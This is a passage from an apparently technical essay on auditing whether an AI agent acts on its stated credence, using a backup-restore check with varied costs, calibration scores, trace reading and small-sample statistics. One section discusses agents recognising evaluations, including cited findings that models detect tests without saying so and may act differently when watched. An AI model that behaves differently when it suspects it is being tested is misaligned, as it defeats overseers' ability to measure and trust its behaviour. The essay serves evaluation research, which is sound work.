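|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | Check | Check | The agent weighs the risk by its credence |
| Skip | Skip | Check | It has a default that yields to high costs |
| Skip | Skip | Skip | It has a default that does not yield |

Suppose the agent gives each of 1,000 backups a 0.97 probability of being complete, and 970 are. Its calibration is perfect, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.0291, whichever of the three patterns it follows. But its earnings depend on the pattern. Over 1,000 tasks in the cheap-check cell, an agent that always skips the check earns 970 − 30 = 940 units, only 20 fewer than one that always checks. That may be a fair exchange for less reasoning, which is the purpose Ross and Schroeder give to belief. In the costly-error cell, an agent that always skips loses 2,030 units, while one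 that always checks earns 920.

An auditor needs to know the agent's credence to interpret the patterns. An agent that weighs every risk will also skip, skip and check if its credence is between 0.99 and 0.9995, and will skip all three times if its credence is above 0.9995. An auditor who saw only the choices could mistake a very confident agent for one with a default.

Setting the cost of the check after measuring the agent's credence reduces this problem. If the agent's answers range from 0.96 to 0.995, the check should cost more than 0.04 in the ordinary cell and less than 0.005 in the cheap-check cell. An agent that weighs the risk will then skip the check in the ordinary cell and run it in the cheap-check cell, wherever its credence lies in that range.

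The trial restore must also be very reliable. Suppose it gives the right result with probability r, whether the backup is complete or faulty. With L at 1 and a credence of 0.97, restoring first and deleting only after a good result is worth

0.97r − 0.03(1 − r) − c = r − 0.03 − c.

If checking deducts 0.01 from the payoff, it yields more than the 0.94 for not checking only if r, the probability that the restore is right, is above 0.98. If the restore were right 95 per cent of the time, an agent that weighed the risk would skip this check but still run the one in the cell where errors carry a larger penalty. It would then behave like an agent with a default. The task should therefore offer a conclusive check and state that it is conclusive.

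When the check is unreliable and the possible loss is large enough, the agent should skip the check and refuse to delete, because even a good result would not be reassuring enough. For a restore that is right 95 per cent of the time and carries a penalty of 0.05, this applies to losses above about 580 units. The auditor should count refusals separately, since an agent that refuses has not ignored the danger.

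### What the trace can add

A trace may help distinguish a default from a very high credence. If the agent writes that a fault has a 0.5 per cent chance and isn't worth 0.01 units to rule out, it is probably weighing the risk. If it skips the 0.01-unit check without mentioning a fault, a default becomes more likely, though the agent may have weighed the risk without writing it down.

The trace can also lag behind the decision, as it did in the maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues. If the trace and the choices conflict, the auditor should score the choices and record the conflict beside them.

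### When the agent's values are unknown

The agent may not value the units as the task instructs. Suppose it weighs the risk with a credence of 0.97 but counts losses at a fifth of their stated size. It then values the expected loss from skipping at 0.006 units in the first two cells, which is less than either price, and at 0.6 in the third. So it skips in the first two cells and checks in the third, although it has no default. It would do the same if it counted losses at any fraction of their stated size between a sixtieth and a third.

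To detect this, the auditor can repeat all three cells and tell the agent the risk, for instance that 3 in 100 backups from this job are faulty.

| Agent | Risk not mentioned | Risk stated as 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the risk at 0.97 | Skip, check, check | Skip, check, check |
| Has a default that yields to high costs | Skip, skip, check | Skip, check, check |
| Weighs the risk at 0.995 | Skip, skip, check | Skip, check, check |
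| Weighs the risk at 0.97 but gives losses a fifth of their weight | Skip, skip, check | Skip, skip, check |
| Gives losses almost no weight | Skip, skip, skip | Skip, skip, skip |

The table assumes that the agent accepts the stated risk and can do the arithmetic. Even then, the second and third agents look the same, so only their measured credences can distinguish them. If an agent doesn't follow the pattern "skip, check, check" even when it knows the risk, its choices in the main test are weak evidence of what it believes.

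The form of the payoffs may also matter, as it did for the weaker models that Smolin and Wilder tested. Working time is a more natural measure than points for a maintenance task. Finishing could save 100 minutes, a restore could take 5 minutes or 1, and a lost database could take 100 minutes or 10,000 to rebuild. These figures keep the payoff ratios in the three cells. If the agent's choices change when minutes replace points, the auditor should report both results.

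### Questions that change the behaviour they measure

Rewarding the agent for an accurate probability can distort its choice, even if the reward encourages an honest answer. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) concludes that, in experiments on people, the incentives researchers use when they ask about confidence typically distort choices.

If the auditor asks for a final forecast in the same conversation as the task and deducts its squared error from the payoff, an agent that hasn't checked expects to lose 0.97 × 0.03² + 0.03 × 0.97² = 0.0291 units. An agent that has run the restore knows the answer and loses nothing. In the ordinary cell, not checking is now worth 0.9109 and checking 0.92, so an agent that weighs the risk will check in all three cells. The auditor can detect this fault by a rise in checking in the ordinary cell, and can fix it by asking for the probability in a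 copy of the conversation, with no reward attached to the task.

A question can also make the agent consider a possibility it had been leaving out. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* describes a system that prompts a model to look for ways its action could be wrong, and for evidence of them, before it acts. On a difficult set of tasks in simulated apps, the same model succeeded 84.7 per cent of the time with this system and 58.4 per cent without it. A rival system, which looked for evidence that the action was right, reached 63.5 per cent when the researchers ran it themselves. Some of the improvement must come from the tests the model then ran. Even so, an auditor who asks, before the agent decides, how the backup might be faulty is likely to change the decision.

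The auditor can use that effect deliberately. In half of the runs, the auditor asks the agent for the probability before it chooses, and in the other half the auditor doesn't ask. If asking makes the agent run the quick check much more often, but the probability the agent states still matches the one from the separate copies, the agent was probably leaving the fault out of its reasoning until it was asked.

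The stated figure may also partly measure readiness to act. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked four models to answer questions and state their confidence. In a later step, the models saw their answers and chose whether to give them to a user or to say "I don't know". Confidence on a scale of verbal labels predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with a median difference of 0.13 in AUROC. For confidence from token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.018.

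An agent that takes the backup for granted might report 0.995 partly because it is ready to delete the old copy. Its default would then look like ordinary weighing at a high credence. Where token probabilities are available, the auditor should compare them with the stated figure. If the two disagree, the price of the check should be low enough to make it worth running even at the higher probability.

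### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test may check more because it is being watched, or less because no real data is at risk. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 conversation records and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for the weakest models to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and within each family of closed models the newest did best. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

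A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six open models they studied. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs gave no sign of recognising a test, and the probe readings hardly predicted which outputs gave such a sign. A trace that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the agent took the task to be real.

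Studies disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem in which steering a model's awareness of a test changed its safety-related behaviour, in different directions for different models. It also cites a later study in which adding or removing statements of awareness in open models' reasoning had at most small effects on their answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. An auditor therefore can't tell from recognition alone whether a result was affected.

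Each trial should start in a new conversation. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) put a series of scenarios to each of its AI characters in a single conversation, and the characters grew more aware of the test as it went on, with one remarking on the "lightning round" of scenarios. An agent that met all three backup cells in a row would see the same log with different prices and could easily work out the test's purpose.

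After each run, the auditor can ask in a copy of the run whether the task looked like a test. One question isn't enough, because the answer can depend on which question is asked. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind some standard test tasks, it classed at most 5 per cent of them as tests, but when they asked where the same tasks came from, it classed more than 89 per cent as tests. The questions may also prompt the model to suspect a test, so the auditor should ask the same questions about records of real maintenance work and check whether the agent can tell real work from tests.

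If the agent checks more often in runs it classes as tests, the auditor should report those runs separately and make the task more realistic. A good starting point is a record of a real job, cut off just before the deletion and continued in a sealed copy of the system. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of test recognition beside every safety result. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

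### Differences between runs and the number of trials

One run in each cell provides almost no evidence, because an agent that skipped or checked at random with equal probability would produce the pattern "skip, skip, check" one time in eight.

An agent's results vary a good deal between runs, even with fixed settings. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst success rates ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. The variation persisted at a temperature of 0, where the software should always pick the most probable token. One agent succeeded in 34.4 per cent of attempts. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9 per cent of the tasks at least once but only 15.5 per cent every time. The auditor should therefore report how often the agent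 checks in each cell, instead of giving the agent a single label.

Small samples also need the right kind of interval. Suppose the agent skips the cheap check in 20 runs out of 20. The usual formula, based on the normal distribution, gives an interval from 100 to 100 per cent, as if there were no uncertainty left. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula is unreliable for small samples, and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no outcomes. For a share s observed in n runs, it is

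(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 20 skips out of 20, it runs from 84 to 100 per cent, so the agent might still run the check one time in seven.

If the agent checks in 14 of 20 runs of the costly-error cell, the interval is 48 to 85 per cent, so the auditor can't conclude that the agent checks more than half the time. With 140 of 200, the interval narrows to between 63 and 76 per cent.

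Before starting, the auditor can work out how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between checking 10 per cent of the time and 30 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, takes about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 59 runs in each cell.

To learn about an agent's general habits, the auditor should use many backups with a few runs each, because repeated runs on one backup can't replace runs on different backups. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures the inconsistency of agents with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. If this is 0.5, 20 runs on each of 10 backups carry about as much information about the agent's general habits as 200 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 19, independent runs. The auditor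 needs many runs on a single backup only to learn about the agent's belief in that backup, and those runs should come from several copies with different earlier reasoning.

Scoring calibration takes the most data. If 97 of 100 backups rated at 0.97 prove complete, the true share could be anywhere from 91.5 to 99.0 per cent. Skipping the check in the ordinary cell is better only if the share is above 95 per cent, so 100 backups are too few to tell whether the agent was right to skip it. If 970 of 1,000 prove complete, the range is 95.7 to 97.9 per cent, which is high enough to show that the agent was right.

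### Reporting the scores

An invented report on the backup agent might look like this. The figures for checking come from one run on each of 100 backups.

| What the auditor scores | Result | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the backup is complete, over all wordings | 0.97 on average; answers from 0.96 to 0.98 | – |
| Calibration: share complete among 1,000 backups rated at 0.97 | 97.0% | 95.7–97.9% |
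| Ordinary cell: runs with a check | 6% | 2.8–12.5% |
| Use in reasoning: runs with the cheap check, risk not mentioned | 12% | 7.0–19.8% |
| The same cell, with the risk stated as 3 per cent | 91% | 83.8–95.2% |
| Response to high costs: runs with a check in the costly-error cell | 88% | 80.2–93.0% |

This agent is well calibrated. It usually leaves the chance of a fault out of its reasoning, but usually considers it when an error would do serious harm. Its credence is well below 0.99, so weighing the risk can't easily explain why it skips easy checks. It does run them once it knows the danger, so it is taking the stakes into account. Accounts of belief differ on whether the danger overrides the agent's belief or temporarily removes it, but the scores are the same either way.

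The auditor should also report what the traces contained and how well the agent could tell the test from real work. Yamin and colleagues' conditional independence test can show whether the agent's choices reflect evidence that its stated probabilities leave out. Policy consistency, the measure Wang and colleagues use, is also worth reporting, but not as a score for belief. At a credence of 0.97, an agent that weighs the risk follows the best policy in all three cells. An agent with a default that yields follows it in only two, so it scores lower because of the habit the audit is meant to find.

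Averaging the scores would hide the most dangerous result. If the agent skipped the check in all 100 runs of the costly-error cell, its credence and calibration would not change, and its good calibration score would still raise the average.
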